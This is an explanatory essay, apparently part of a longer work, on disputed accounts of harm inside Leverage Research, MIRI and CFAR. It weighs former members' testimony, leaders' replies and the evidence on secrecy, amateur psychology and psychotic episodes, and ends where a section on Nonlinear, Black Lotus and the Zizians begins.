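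The four conditions might do more to explain why nobody stopped Sam Bankman-Fried. But professional investors put more than $1 billion into FTX without living in the penthouse or sharing his cause, so people could be fooled without close ties to him. Unlike most investors, effective altruist leaders had been warned by people who had worked with him. They may have discounted the warnings because their projects depended on his money, or because they did not see a quarrel among a startup's founders as a sign of fraud. Effective Ventures published only a summary of the investigation, which does not settle the question.

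## Former members' accounts of Leverage Research

No public inquiry followed the breakup of Leverage Research in 2019, so outsiders know about the group mostly from former members, their friends and the organization itself. They largely agree about how members lived and worked, but disagree about how many people Leverage harmed, how literally anyone there believed in demons, and whether the research discovered anything.

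### Connection Theory and the techniques built on it

Geoff Anders planned his career as a teenager. The writer Lydia Laurenson, in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), describes a chart he made of the plan, which starts with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ends with improving the world as much as possible. While studying for a doctorate in philosophy, he drafted Connection Theory, which holds that people have certain basic goals and act to achieve them. According to the theory, a bad habit persists because some belief makes it seem necessary, and a person who finds and changes that belief will lose the habit.

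Anders founded Leverage in 2011. He told the software billionaire Jaan Tallinn that the world's worst problems remained unsolved mainly because people understood human behavior poorly. He also showed Tallinn a spreadsheet of working weeks longer than 100 hours. Tallinn gave $100,000, and Peter Thiel later gave hundreds of thousands more.

Members could study almost anything. Nevin Freeman, the fifth employee, used to tell recruits that they could work on AI, aging or factory farming if they convinced the group that they were smart, benevolent and driven enough. Nearly everyone also spent hours on the group's psychological techniques, hoping to become far more capable, though few had any training in psychology.

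The main technique was charting. A member drew boxes for their own actions and beliefs, joined them with arrows, and looked for the belief behind a problem. Freeman, for example, felt uncomfortable walking past strangers. He and a colleague traced the discomfort to his ideas about how society decides who is creepy, and discussed those ideas until he felt them change. He told Laurenson that he relaxed at once and was less anxious in public afterwards. Members called this work "debugging", a term borrowed from programming.

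Brennan describes a companion technique, belief reporting, in which people firmly intended to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. This could lead them to treat a passing mood as a settled belief. Someone merely annoyed with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

Bodywork became important in 2017, after a funder sent the group a teacher. Practitioners touched a person's body to try to bring about mental changes. Emily Crotteau, who had joined in 2015, helped develop a version in which she touched and "read" someone while a colleague charted them. She sometimes named beliefs or images the person had not been aware of.

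Paid staff had to do charting with a trainer who also evaluated their work, according to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, an anonymous post from 2021. The trainer was therefore both manager and therapist. A client might admit to doubts about the project in order to work through them, but this would give the trainer a reason to withhold a promotion. The trainer could also dismiss any objection as one more belief to debug. The sessions were hard on trainers too. Brennan writes that a trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might lie awake with panic attacks caused by her own sessions.

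### Living and working in one building

Members worked in a four-story apartment building near Lake Merritt in Oakland. Nobody had to live there, but the anonymous author estimates that half the members did, and says the group particularly encouraged newcomers to move in. Laurenson says some foreign members had visas that depended on their jobs. A serious quarrel with the leadership could have led to those members losing the right to stay in the country.

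Many people loved Leverage at first. They sang sea shanties, put on plays and went out for food at two in the morning, and Crotteau remembers the early years as idyllic. They also looked for signs that they were becoming a cult, though knowing the signs evidently did not protect them. They repeatedly watched a video called "How to Start a Cult", and a documentary about a filmmaker who pretends to be a guru and ends up with sincere followers.

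The anonymous author says that members had to sign an agreement that prohibited publishing almost anything, and that one member was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated topics without permission. Tyler Alterman, who moved into the building in 2014, told Laurenson that the operations team thought intelligence services might want to hack the group in ten years. In 2015 Anders tested how well members could keep secrets. He told established members to withhold certain information from the new trainees, and the trainees to find it out. The trainees failed, although both groups lived in the same building.

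There is less evidence about secrecy between research groups. Laurenson describes one incident from around the end of 2017, when a researcher in the sociology group tried to copy files from a Leverage server for her own work. This set off an alert and made her look like a hacker. She left soon after the argument that followed.

According to the anonymous post, members believed that no other organization had a workable plan and that they had no chance of saving the world anywhere else. The plan was to develop better theories of people and societies, gain power, and eventually take over the government of the United States or the world in order to improve it. In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a discussion page for a former member's essay, a person who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 similarly recalls that members meant to turn themselves into people like Elon Musk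 and take over the world, and that they worked about 80 hours a week. The visitor never saw a nondisclosure agreement, so the rules may have become stricter later or applied only to staff.

Leverage's own description is milder. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, who became its spokesperson in 2019 after the breakup, called it partly "a general world improvement project". Several former members told Laurenson that their colleagues disagreed about almost everything, so members probably did not all believe in the plan to the same degree. Even so, a number of former members told Laurenson they had exhausted themselves and done things they considered psychologically dangerous because they cared about one another and wanted Leverage to survive.

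### From a theory to demons

Anders introduced Leverage to LessWrong's readers in January 2012, and many were skeptical of Connection Theory. According to one reader's later summary, Yudkowsky asked what the theory predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. Anders replied, roughly, that it made no general predictions but could predict an individual well once somebody had mapped that person's beliefs in detail. Another reader pointed out that anyone who studies a person so closely can make good predictions, whether or not the theory is true. In 2014, a critic argued that Leverage's paper on the theory had counted doubtful predictions as successes. A Leverage employee answered that the paper was obsolete, and Leverage had already taken it off its website.

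These objections were specific, and Leverage got them for free. Jeff Kaufman, who visited the Oakland house in 2014, thinks the disappointing response led members to stop seeing publication as a way to get useful feedback. In his account, as their ideas and vocabulary diverged from everyone else's, they came to feel that outsiders lacked the background to judge the work. Hesketh-Rowe explains the silence more practically, writing that Leverage wanted to cover many topics quickly, that some results seemed dangerous to share, and that explaining unusual methods takes a lot of time. Both accounts could be true, since a group that has already met skepticism has less reason to spend time on explanations.

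Members also lowered their standard of evidence. Alterman had worked in psychology laboratories and was losing faith in the field because many of its results failed to replicate. Anders asked him to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another with the same result. Anders asked whether he would need a controlled experiment to believe in the pill. Alterman and others concluded that they could find important truths by looking for effects too large to miss.

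The argument works for floating, because people never float otherwise and anyone in the room can see it happen. But anxiety and headaches come and go. If 40 people each charted ten problems, and one problem in ten would have improved anyway, the group would have 40 success stories even if charting did nothing. One researcher who suffered from cluster headaches charted her beliefs about a nerve that a doctor had linked to them. She told Laurenson that the headaches had been much better in the eight years since. That may be due to charting, but a single case cannot rule out a remission that would have happened anyway. Members also used charting to improve their scores in a fast computer game, where they could measure the results. But they were playing the game obsessively at the time, and practice improves scores too.

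Bodywork produced even weaker evidence. During one session, Anders pictured a warehouse with packages moving on conveyor belts, and Crotteau and another colleague exclaimed that they had found the same warehouse. The match impressed them, but people who live and work together and discuss their inner lives every day are likely to share images. To learn anything from the match, they would have had to write down what they saw separately, before talking.

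When some colleagues said they could sense information about a person from several feet away, Freeman proposed testing whether they could tell if someone was behind a wall. A person who was guessing would get 15 or more of 20 trials right about 2% of the time, so an afternoon of trials could have given useful evidence. Colleagues brought him other examples instead, and each time he could think of an ordinary way they might have got the information.

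According to Brennan, researchers came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other cues that people notice unconsciously, and they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor. People do pick up moods from one another, so the idea was not absurd. Over time, though, Brennan writes, many researchers became convinced that the occult was a real and powerful way to manipulate the subconscious. Laurenson's sources preferred the term "intention objects" for things they sensed in the mind's eye that seemed to have a will of their own, and only some called them demons. The sources also stress that beliefs varied even within a single team.

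People at Leverage had come to see the side effects of its psychology program as normal, much as NASA had with O-ring damage. Leverage's handbook told recruits to expect shaking, nightmares, paranoia and severe depression. James Dama, a physical chemist who moved in during 2017, heard screaming and hysterical crying through the walls, and colleagues assured him that this was a standard result of the program. When a technique's promoters list its harms in advance, each new case can look like a sign that the technique is working.

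On July 4, 2018, Crotteau held a meeting about the safety of bodywork. She listed problems she had seen, including fevers, exhaustion and bad headaches, and her colleagues added panic attacks, paralysis and rashes. She recommended doing less bodywork. She says Anders rebuked her soon afterwards for making people less willing to experiment, while Anders says he thought she and her friends were trying to monopolize bodywork. Laurenson suspects money also mattered, because bodywork was a quick way to impress funders. In 2017 Anders had promised Thiel that Leverage would find or create ten "masters" of their disciplines within three years. Crotteau thought about leaving but stayed, because she expected things to get worse and did not want to abandon her colleagues.

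That autumn some members decided that intention objects were contagious. Tee Barnett, who had joined that year, says his team told him he was passing them on without knowing it, like germs, and asked him to stop seeing a good friend. He refused and left the team. Teams that already competed for status and funding now suspected each other of deliberate attacks. Members later called these months the "Intention War". Brennan reports that even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries meant working around people's beliefs about magic. Members who believed in the danger could see anyone who denied it as reckless about infecting others.

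Anders was in a poor position to settle any of this. He had relationships with employees, and in April 2018 one of them found out about a secret romance between him and another colleague. Many members thought his private life affected which projects got resources. He told Laurenson that keeping the secret was the worst thing he had done, and that he had reasoned much less well during this time, possibly because of the psychological experiments.

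On June 30, 2019, Anders gathered everyone in the room where photographs on a wall showed who worked with whom, said that the group had stopped fulfilling its function, and took the photographs down. Hesketh-Rowe described the breakup as a management problem, saying that the teams had developed their own cultures and plans and that Leverage needed more central direction, but many people had joined because they wanted freedom. Laurenson's sources describe fear and betrayal. The two explanations are compatible, since teams that thought their colleagues might infect them would have been very hard to coordinate. But a reader who had only Hesketh-Rowe's explanation would not know what the conflict was about.

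### Who tells the story

Zoe Curzi, a former researcher, published the most influential account in October 2021. Her essay described months of near-constant terror of "being mentally invaded" and hours of prayer to rid herself of demons she thought she had caught from colleagues. In *Post-Leverage Effects in More Detail*, a supplement to the essay, she recalls believing at first that any therapist who lacked Leverage's tools was a hack. When the tools did not help her, she blamed herself for not trying hard enough, since she had been "trained by the best in the world". If other members reasoned this way, the tools could fail repeatedly without anyone treating the failures as evidence against them.

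Former colleagues told Laurenson that they supported Curzi, and some were grateful to her, though many thought she had described other people inaccurately. Someone from Curzi's team said that much of what she reported was the opposite of what had happened. Curzi also wrote that she believed at least one person had suffered a "psychic break". Laurenson contacted the person she thought Curzi most likely meant, who denied it. She also contacted a supervisor, who had noticed nothing wrong. Laurenson concluded that there was little evidence of psychosis at Leverage, but a former intern says that several people clearly had psychotic breaks. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without medical records.

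Cathleen, the former head of operations, responded in December 2021 with a long defense of attempting hard things. She wrote that the group had made groundbreaking discoveries about the mind, and that anyone who looked deeply enough should expect to discover strange things. But she also described how badly the final conflict had hurt people who relied on Leverage for their friends, income and plans. Another former employee, writing anonymously in October 2021, remembered kind people, respect for personal boundaries and the best intellectual environment of their life. They said the worst part was hostility from effective altruists and rationalists, including hate mail. They also knew at least two former employees who had seriously negative experiences.

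Anders then ran an internal inquiry and published its findings in 2022. It attributed many of the bad experiences to the difficulty of an intense, unusual project and of psychological self-improvement. Crotteau and Dama, who took part, told Laurenson that they felt it had whitewashed what happened. The findings may be sincere, but the founder was investigating events in which his own decisions were at issue, whereas FTX's customers had a court-appointed examiner.

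In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'*, Laurenson discloses many ties of her own. Dama is a close friend, she went on several dates with a former member who was not a source, and she did some paid work for a coaching program run by Crotteau and Barnett. She has also had spiritual experiences that she considers similar to those at Leverage. *New York Magazine* had commissioned the article, but she withdrew it because she thought any version it published would be subtly hostile to the group. She then accepted $35,000, partly to pay for fact-checkers, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, though she says she was told he had no part in the grant. She recorded 16 interviews with Anders and let none of her sources read the article in advance.

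In *Crying Through the Walls*, David Morris, who has written a book attacking the movement around Sam Bankman-Fried, calls Laurenson's article "paid propaganda". He objects to the grant and says that she hardly examines whether Leverage was a cult. Much of his article is personal abuse, but Laurenson did have a conflict of interest. It probably affected her interpretation more than her facts, since she published a good deal that embarrasses Anders, and Morris himself relies on her evidence of harm. The former intern thought that almost everything in Laurenson's article was literally true but that it left out lies to outsiders and an attempt to take over the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity central to that movement. Hesketh-Rowe, who had run the charity in 2018, apologized in 2019 for Leverage's "adversarial" approach to neighboring organizations. She described unilateral efforts to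 build the movement, but not a takeover.

| Account | Author's position | On harm | On the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* | Anonymous friend of several members | Some members severely harmed, others glad they took part | Charting helped some people and left others feeling fragmented |
| Curzi's essay | Researcher who left in 2019 | Severe and lasting | The techniques themselves did damage |
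| Cathleen's reply | Former head of operations | The final conflict hurt many people | Important discoveries |
| Inquiry of 2022 | Run by Anders, the founder | Came largely from the difficulty of the project | Self-improvement carries risks |
| Laurenson | Friend of several members | Widespread distress, little evidence of psychosis | Possibly onto something real |
| Morris | Longtime critic of the movement | Serious | Nothing of intellectual value |

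Leverage's critics and defenders agree that members practiced amateur therapy on one another and published little, and that the group ended in bitter conflict, so those points are fairly certain. Nobody has a reliable count of how many members were harmed. Former members who suffered have a reason to write about it, but some may be too afraid or ashamed, and those who had a good experience may not want to be publicly linked to a supposed cult.

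### What the research produced

Kaufman read the original paper on Connection Theory and four research reports that Anders released in 2020 and 2021, three on how groups reach consensus and one on increasing intelligence. He found nothing in them to support the talk of major discoveries. He accepts that people can have good reasons not to write up valuable results, but thinks it more likely that Leverage made no major discoveries. Leverage staff corrected errors in his draft but still disagree with his conclusion.

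Kaufman and Anders turned their disagreement into a bet. If, by October 2032, a Leverage paper based mainly on research from before 2019 has at least 100 citations from people who never worked there, Kaufman will give $100 to a charity Anders chooses. Otherwise, Anders will give $100 to a charity Kaufman chooses. Citations are a crude measure of value, but they agreed in advance on what would count as being wrong, which the group seldom did while it was running.

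In January 2023 Leverage Research acknowledged that much of its earlier social science was still unpublished. It had begun releasing its psychological tools so that outsiders could test them, which its critics had needed in 2012. Some people outside the group had already tried charting with coaches and told the anonymous author that it helped them greatly. Their reports make charting worth testing. But the same author compares it to several existing kinds of therapy, so a benefit would not show that Connection Theory is true.

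Former members have pointed to apparent confirmation in a therapist's 2023 book on Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy that treats the mind as a collection of parts. The book describes "unattached burdens", which the therapist says one could also call demons, and methods for removing them that resemble Leverage's. Laurenson takes this as a sign that the two groups arrived at the same methods independently. But she also reports that Leverage had built Internal Family Systems into its techniques, so the groups had a common starting point.

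The staff changed how they work. Leverage Research (2021) reported a team of four, and a later question-and-answer page, *Leverage Research*, lists a separation between work and personal life and much more public communication among the differences from the old organization. Critics had complained about both issues, among others.

### Teams with something to build

Leverage contained many small teams under one leader. Brennan's interviewees said that some stayed basically normal to the end, while in others "everyone was a victim and everyone was a perpetrator". As with the other groups Brennan studied, the teams that did better tended to have goals in the outside world. Freeman's team founded Reserve, a cryptocurrency company meant to earn money for the rest of the group. Its token, launched in 2019, had a total market value of more than $60 million in late June 2026. The teams that spent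 ten hours at a time debugging one another did worst, and members recognized at the time that these teams were more cultlike.

This comparison is more informative than most stories of failed groups because the teams shared a founder and a set of secrecy rules, and many of their members shared a building. Those conditions cannot by themselves explain why some teams fell apart and others did not. The nature of the work is a plausible explanation. A cryptocurrency company finds out whether its software runs and whether anyone wants to buy its product, whereas two people discussing their hidden motives have only each other's accounts to rely on.

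But people chose their teams, and those with painful problems may have been drawn to psychology. Dama, who told Laurenson that he still has panic attacks so severe that he cannot drive, is a partial exception. He moved to California to join Leverage's startup incubator and began working full-time in psychology only after the incubator fell apart. But an early bodywork session had helped persuade him to come, and he had suffered from terrible nightmares for years, so his case does not settle the matter. The conditions shared by all the teams may also have made the psychology teams worse, because a bad therapy group does more damage when its members live in the same building.

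### How far Leverage was an AI safety organization

Most members decided early on that nobody could pursue AI research safely and left it alone. Newcomers studied a summary of what to take seriously about AI, but Laurenson describes no AI research team. Leverage was connected to AI safety through people and money. Freeman had been a visiting fellow at MIRI and gave half his salary to people working on AI before he redirected that money to Anders. The 2014 visitor, who also knew several of the neighboring organizations, rated Leverage about nine out of ten for distorting its members' sense of reality and rated none of the others, including MIRI and CFAR, above seven.

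Leverage had a charismatic leader, shared housing and strict secrecy. Its members thought the fate of the world was at stake, but unlike most AI safety groups, they had no date by which they expected dangerous AI to arrive. The nearest thing to a deadline was the promise of ten masters in three years. The case therefore provides little evidence about the effect of short timelines, and is more useful as a warning about research that only insiders can evaluate. An AI safety team has more in common with Leverage's psychologists if it works in secret on theories about systems nobody has built yet. Teams that test their ideas on working models and let outsiders repeat the tests are more like Reserve.

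## Disputed accounts of MIRI and CFAR

In 2017 MIRI began a secret research program, which outsiders could not check, to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to make safe. Jessica Taylor, who worked there from 2015 until June 2017, became psychotic a few months after leaving and later described how she thought the organization had contributed. MIRI's leadership and several people from CFAR responded publicly. Much of what outsiders know about both groups therefore comes from named people correcting one another.

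### Research kept private by default

MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained its new policy of keeping most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

MIRI called its work "deconfusion", which meant turning vague ideas, such as aiming an AI at a goal, into precise ones. It took as a model the physicist Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with intuitions about electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later expressed in a few equations. Staff thought publishing their own half-formed notes would take a lot of time and help few people.

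They also could not tell in advance which ideas were dangerous, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers faster, so a safety idea of that kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory helped researchers invent programs that recognize cats in photographs, though the theory cannot do this by itself. A good theory of safe AI might likewise help somebody build dangerous AI, and it might be years before anyone realized this.

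The last main reason was psychological. Researchers said they shied away from promising ideas when they worried about where publication might lead, and that they thought more freely in closed rooms and at closed retreats. Under the policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its risks before releasing it more widely. These reports are weak evidence, because nobody measured whether the ideas were better.

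MIRI expected to get less feedback from outside scientists, have more trouble recruiting, and give donors less to judge it by. It considered these drawbacks substantial but still expected to work faster overall.

Two years later, Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year on all its activities.

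MIRI corrected itself by announcing this, even though it depended on donors. But outsiders still can't tell whether a good reviewer would have found the flaw in a month, or whether publishing the ideas would have done any harm. A year earlier, MIRI had reported "steady progress" on the same research, along with disappointment at its concrete results. Outsiders can't check either report without seeing the work. MIRI published some research in these years, but described it as unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

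By MIRI's account, urgency and shared housing both helped it change course. Soares said the work was going too slowly given how soon human-level AI might arrive. Many researchers spent 2020 living together in rural quarantine groups, and MIRI credited this arrangement with faster feedback and more changes of direction, the biggest being the move away from the failing project. MIRI did not compare these researchers with others who lived apart, and three disappointing years might have been enough to change their minds.

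### What Taylor saw, heard and concluded

The secrecy Taylor describes began before MIRI announced its policy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (October 2021), she recalls that the leaders' timelines shortened in early 2017 and that many colleagues then began secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She also recalls an instruction not to ask about them, which was stricter than the later policy, since that policy was supposed to let people share ideas freely inside MIRI.

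Taylor expected human-level AI to take longer than the leaders did. She wanted to publish a forecast, but she says others argued that an open discussion among rationalists would make AI arrive sooner and so put everyone in more danger. Someone in the community told her that disagreeing about timelines meant claiming to be better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging whose reasoning to trust. Taylor says Yudkowsky would have strongly rejected this argument, which suggests that followers can demand more deference than their leader wants.

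Some of her experience counts in MIRI's favor. Her calendar was not overbooked, and nobody pressed her to sign a nondisclosure agreement. She turned down a job at Google to work at MIRI and does not regret it.

Her second essay, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), describes the psychotic episode in more detail. That autumn, three to four months after leaving MIRI, she took a psychedelic drug and then lost three nights of sleep. She came to believe that she was evil and was harming people with her mind. She spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was then severely depressed for months.

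Other parts of Taylor's account are secondhand. She knew of at least three more people in the immediate social circle of MIRI and CFAR, not all of them employees, who had entered psychiatric institutions. She had also heard that Soares complained that Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI, was distracting "his" employees. Soares says he was talking about someone else, and Taylor no longer remembers who told her it was Vassar.

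Her explanation of why she became ill is an inference. She had spent more than a year in a place where people seriously considered whether a blog post could help destroy the world, and she asks whether it is surprising that she came to believe her thoughts could do so. Her job had also involved thinking about futures in which AI tortures enormous numbers of people. These experiences probably explain what her delusions were about, but they are weaker evidence about why she had delusions at all. People who become psychotic for other reasons also draw on their own lives and worries, and the drug and lost sleep may have been enough to cause her psychosis.

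Taylor argues that MIRI asked a lot of its staff and donors because of what it said it might achieve, but secrecy kept them from seeing the evidence for those hopes or the evidence that secrecy was necessary, so they had to trust the leaders on both points. This is her best argument about secrecy, and it does not depend on her illness or her memory.

### What MIRI's leadership remembered

Soares first replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them but had misunderstood him. For example, she had described a plan to save the world in which a limited AI would design technology to copy a human mind into a computer. He said this was only his most concrete idea, and by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor added a link to his correction. In December he gave his own version of several other conversations in a reply to *Occupational Infohazards*.

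| Subject | What Taylor remembers | What Soares remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | A meeting at which leaders told researchers not to ask about one another's work | Researchers wanted privacy, each project's leader chose how much, and he tried to end a long debate about it |
| Designing human-level AI | He said the pieces probably existed already and that she could work out how to assemble them | He made an exasperated remark about how little anyone could rule out, and recommended a routine exercise in sketching a safe AI |
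| Talking to Vassar | Leaders threatened her ability to keep doing so | He forbade nobody to talk to anyone, but may have said that he doubted the talks would help her research |
| Other AI companies | Leaders called them impossible to persuade, so MIRI had to compete | They would be hard to persuade in time, but were worth talking to |

Soares and Taylor may both be remembering honestly. Soares wrote that he would eventually have dismissed Taylor if her research had not recovered, and that he thought her long talks with Vassar made that less likely. An employee could easily take that opinion as a threat, even from a manager who kept saying she was free to disagree. Nobody has produced notes from the meeting about secret projects, so outsiders can't tell whether he announced a rule or described a courtesy.

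Soares fully conceded one point. In 2017 Taylor had told Soares, her manager, that a MIRI blog post misled readers by sounding excited about OpenAI when MIRI's leaders had serious worries about the company. He defended the wording at the time. Four years later, long after she had left, he publicly called the post a mistake, credited her with seeing this early, and said he would no longer write in an official voice that was less candid than his own.

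### What people at CFAR confirmed and denied

A commenter using the name PhoenixFriend then made harsher charges against CFAR. Duncan Sabien, who worked there from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran the main workshops for about two of those years, responded to them one by one.

He confirmed that staff had to take part in "circling", a group exercise in which people talk about their feelings toward one another. He refused for several months, until he learned that it was part of his job. He also agreed that CFAR had stopped developing substantially new material, which bothered him a lot. But he had not noticed the drug use that PhoenixFriend called common among the leaders, and had seen staff discourage workshop participants from using psychedelics. His relationships with family and friends outside had grown stronger, whereas PhoenixFriend said that employees grew apart from theirs. It seemed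 "outright false" to him that leaders controlled people by casting them as characters in stories, though he allowed that this could have happened at another time or out of his sight.

He partly agreed about deference. He said people tended to discuss ideas that interested Anna Salamon, who led CFAR for much of this time, while other ideas had trouble getting attention. He did not think she encouraged this, and had often seen her try hard to stop people from relying on her first reactions. Charismatic leadership can therefore narrow a group's attention even when the leader tries to prevent it.

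Sabien also explained why his not having seen something is limited evidence that it didn't happen. A CFAR volunteer who mistreated other people had consistently behaved well around him, and people who saw the misconduct didn't tell him because they assumed he already knew. In 2018, CFAR apologized for its dealings with this volunteer, and it published a fuller account six months later. The account's main author said that he and Salamon had spent dozens of hours, and probably more than a hundred, searching for bias in their own reasoning. A critic accepted that the fuller account was candid but said CFAR must have known many of the added facts from the start.

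Staff also had incomplete knowledge of one another. One employee who joined in 2016 said that, to his knowledge, no CFAR staff member had ever had a psychotic episode. Salamon recalled that a peripheral staff member in the early years had left for a mental institution, plausibly in part because of stress at work, though the person also had an earlier condition unknown to CFAR.

Several of these people objected most to Taylor's comparison with Leverage. Salamon had at first written that Taylor's essay spoke for her, and two colleagues called this misleading. They said that CFAR did not make staff promise to speak well of it and that its leaders had not slept with subordinates. Salamon agreed. She guessed that an ordinary American would be at least ten times as horrified by the life of a member of Leverage's psychology team in 2018–2019 as by that of a typical MIRI or CFAR employee. But she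 also estimated that CFAR's early staff were harmed about a tenth as much per person as people in the worst parts of Leverage, and she said that this was a lot.

Taylor argued that Leverage handled strange beliefs better, because members could discuss them openly and she knew of nobody there who had ended up in a hospital or jail. The comparison is weak, since former members disagree about whether people at Leverage became psychotic. The evidence for Salamon's ranking is better, although her "ten times" is only an impression. One of the colleagues withdrew his own "order of magnitude" claim because he had not said what he was measuring. He also thought that MIRI had felt more urgency than Leverage.

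Salamon criticized her own conduct more specifically. In a comment that Taylor quotes, she says she told no outright falsehoods but was more manipulative than she let on, and "hoarded information to have more control of people". She thought others had gone along partly because it was easier and partly because the work made everyone feel important. Her admission supports Taylor's broader claim that information did not flow freely, though many of Taylor's details remain in dispute.

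### The argument about Michael Vassar

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, thought Taylor had left out the most important cause. In a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, he wrote that Vassar and his friends saw ordinary society as corrupt, and tried to free people from it through confrontational conversations and, at least sometimes, large amounts of psychedelic drugs. According to Alexander, most and perhaps all of the people in the cluster of psychoses Taylor described had been involved with Vassar's circle or with the Zizians, a small group that had turned against CFAR. He said he did not have hard evidence for every point.

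Vassar disagreed. After speaking to him, Alexander added to the comment that Vassar might not have been a central member of the group in which the psychoses occurred, though he still suspected that Vassar had unintentionally contributed to them through his ideas.

Taylor's *Occupational Infohazards* answers the charges. She writes that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that his criticism of MIRI came as a relief because she had already noticed problems. She had heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic without much contact with him or the Zizians. Alexander had written that Vassar's circle discouraged treatment. According to Taylor, her friends cared for her at home for about a week and then, in communication with Vassar, decided to send her to a hospital. In a message from that October, Vassar wrote about such breakdowns, "We really don't want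 this happening so frequently." Taylor also reports that a medicine he suggested for her insomnia made her psychosis worse.

Two other people who knew Vassar and had been psychotic said he was not the main cause of their psychosis, and one of them said he had criticized her casual drug use. A third wrote that Vassar had been central to his delusions, but he and Vassar had hardly spoken. These accounts weaken Alexander's explanation, but they don't rule out that Vassar influenced people indirectly through friends.

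A friend of Vassar's offered another explanation for the pattern: Vassar had said he sought out people who scored high on a personality trait called psychoticism. If 3% of such people became psychotic over some period, compared with 1% of everyone else, a circle made up only of them would have three times the usual rate even if Vassar had no effect on anyone. MIRI's defenders could make the same argument about an organization that recruited people for their willingness to take strange ideas seriously. Chance could also account for some of the cases.

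Rationalists had just been criticizing Leverage because its members believed that people could plant harmful things in one another's minds. Alexander, a psychiatrist, was now attributing something similar to one man's conversation. When Taylor pointed this out, Alexander agreed that it was "very awkward".

In the discussion of her second essay, Taylor said that she wanted to keep Vassar from taking the blame because he was her friend, and that she had probably written more like a lawyer as a result. Critics there, including Sabien, complained that she presented interpretations as events. In one case, she had written in her summary that MIRI claimed to know a working design for human-level AI, but she rewrote the sentence, since the conversation she described supported only the weaker claim that the pieces might exist.

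Sleep loss, drugs, a stressful job and a suspicious circle of friends could all have contributed, but this evidence isn't enough to determine how much each was to blame. Taylor calls her guess about the individuals "highly-uncertain".

### Salamon on living in an emergency

Salamon had written about a milder kind of disorientation in January 2020, almost two years before Taylor's essay. She observed that people who begin to take the danger from AI seriously can lose their ordinary reasons for doing things. Saving for retirement or having children makes sense if the future will be roughly normal, and a person who stops believing this may have nothing to replace that belief. She also worried about CFAR's teachers. Working on some problems teaches people more about the world, but trying to steer a workshop participant toward working on AI can reward methods that leave both teacher and participant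 thinking less clearly.

In July 2022 she discussed what people should change about their lives in an emergency. Her answer depended partly on how long the emergency would last. Someone with five hours to solve a problem may be right to skip sleep, while someone with a year will probably do better sleeping normally.

Suppose a researcher gets 20% more done by giving up rest and friends, but burns out and stops after two years. Over five years, that researcher does 2.4 years of normal work, less than half of what a colleague with steady habits would do. If only the first two years matter, however, the researcher who burns out gets more done. Believing that timelines are short can therefore make self-neglect look rational, and an overconfident forecast of short timelines can do real damage.

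Salamon's answer also depended on whether anyone knows what to do. A person putting out a kitchen fire can ignore everything else for ten minutes. Nobody knows how to make very advanced AI safe, so even if such AI is coming soon, people working on it also need rest, curiosity and time for things that seem irrelevant, which help them notice when they are on the wrong track. The essays are her reflections, not a study, but she had seen many people encounter these ideas at workshops and was partly describing what had gone wrong under her own leadership.

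### What the open argument could and could not do

A group can go without criticism for years even if no contract forbids it. Taylor published more than four years after she left MIRI. In that time, MIRI had announced its secrecy policy and given up on the main research the policy was meant to protect. She wrote that she had stayed silent largely out of fear, and that the warm response to Zoe Curzi's essay about Leverage made it easier to speak. Sabien had also said little since leaving in 2018. Nobody had asked him to sign anything, but he was keeping to an ordinary truce in which former employees and employers do not criticize each other. PhoenixFriend still did not feel able to use a real name.

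Once people spoke, they fixed many errors within days or weeks. Taylor corrected her wording, Salamon withdrew a misleading endorsement, and Soares admitted a mistake. They were much less able to resolve disagreements about private conversations from 2017, for which each side had only its own memory. Written rules from the time, or an investigator who could interview people in confidence, might have settled some of these questions. Neither MIRI nor CFAR has published an outside investigation of that period.

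Readers' votes were a poor guide to who was right. Taylor's first essay had a score above 200 before Alexander commented on it. By December the essay had fallen to 61 and his comment stood at 382, even though he had said that his evidence was incomplete. For her second essay, with her permission, LessWrong tried letting readers vote separately on whether a comment was worth reading and whether they agreed with it. The forum later made this standard for comments. Readers can now reward a useful objection without endorsing it, but they still lack evidence that only the people involved have.

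Both organizations have since changed direction. In *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published a book arguing for halting advanced AI. Outsiders can criticize these public arguments far more easily than they could MIRI's private research. CFAR announced new workshops that same month, after about five quiet years. Salamon asked people to call it "a" center for applied rationality instead of "the" center, so that it would not seem to be the only place for such work.

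## Interviews, rival documents and court records on Nonlinear, Black Lotus and the Zizians

Nonlinear, Black Lotus and the Zizians have little in common except that outsiders' evidence about them comes from interviews, documents that opponents published against each other, and court records. The cases differ greatly in seriousness. The dispute over Nonlinear is about how its founders treated two employees. Former members of Black Lotus describe sexual misconduct and pressure to take drugs. Authorities have linked people known as the Zizians to six violent deaths, while the other two cases involve no killings.

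### Nonlinear's live-in employees

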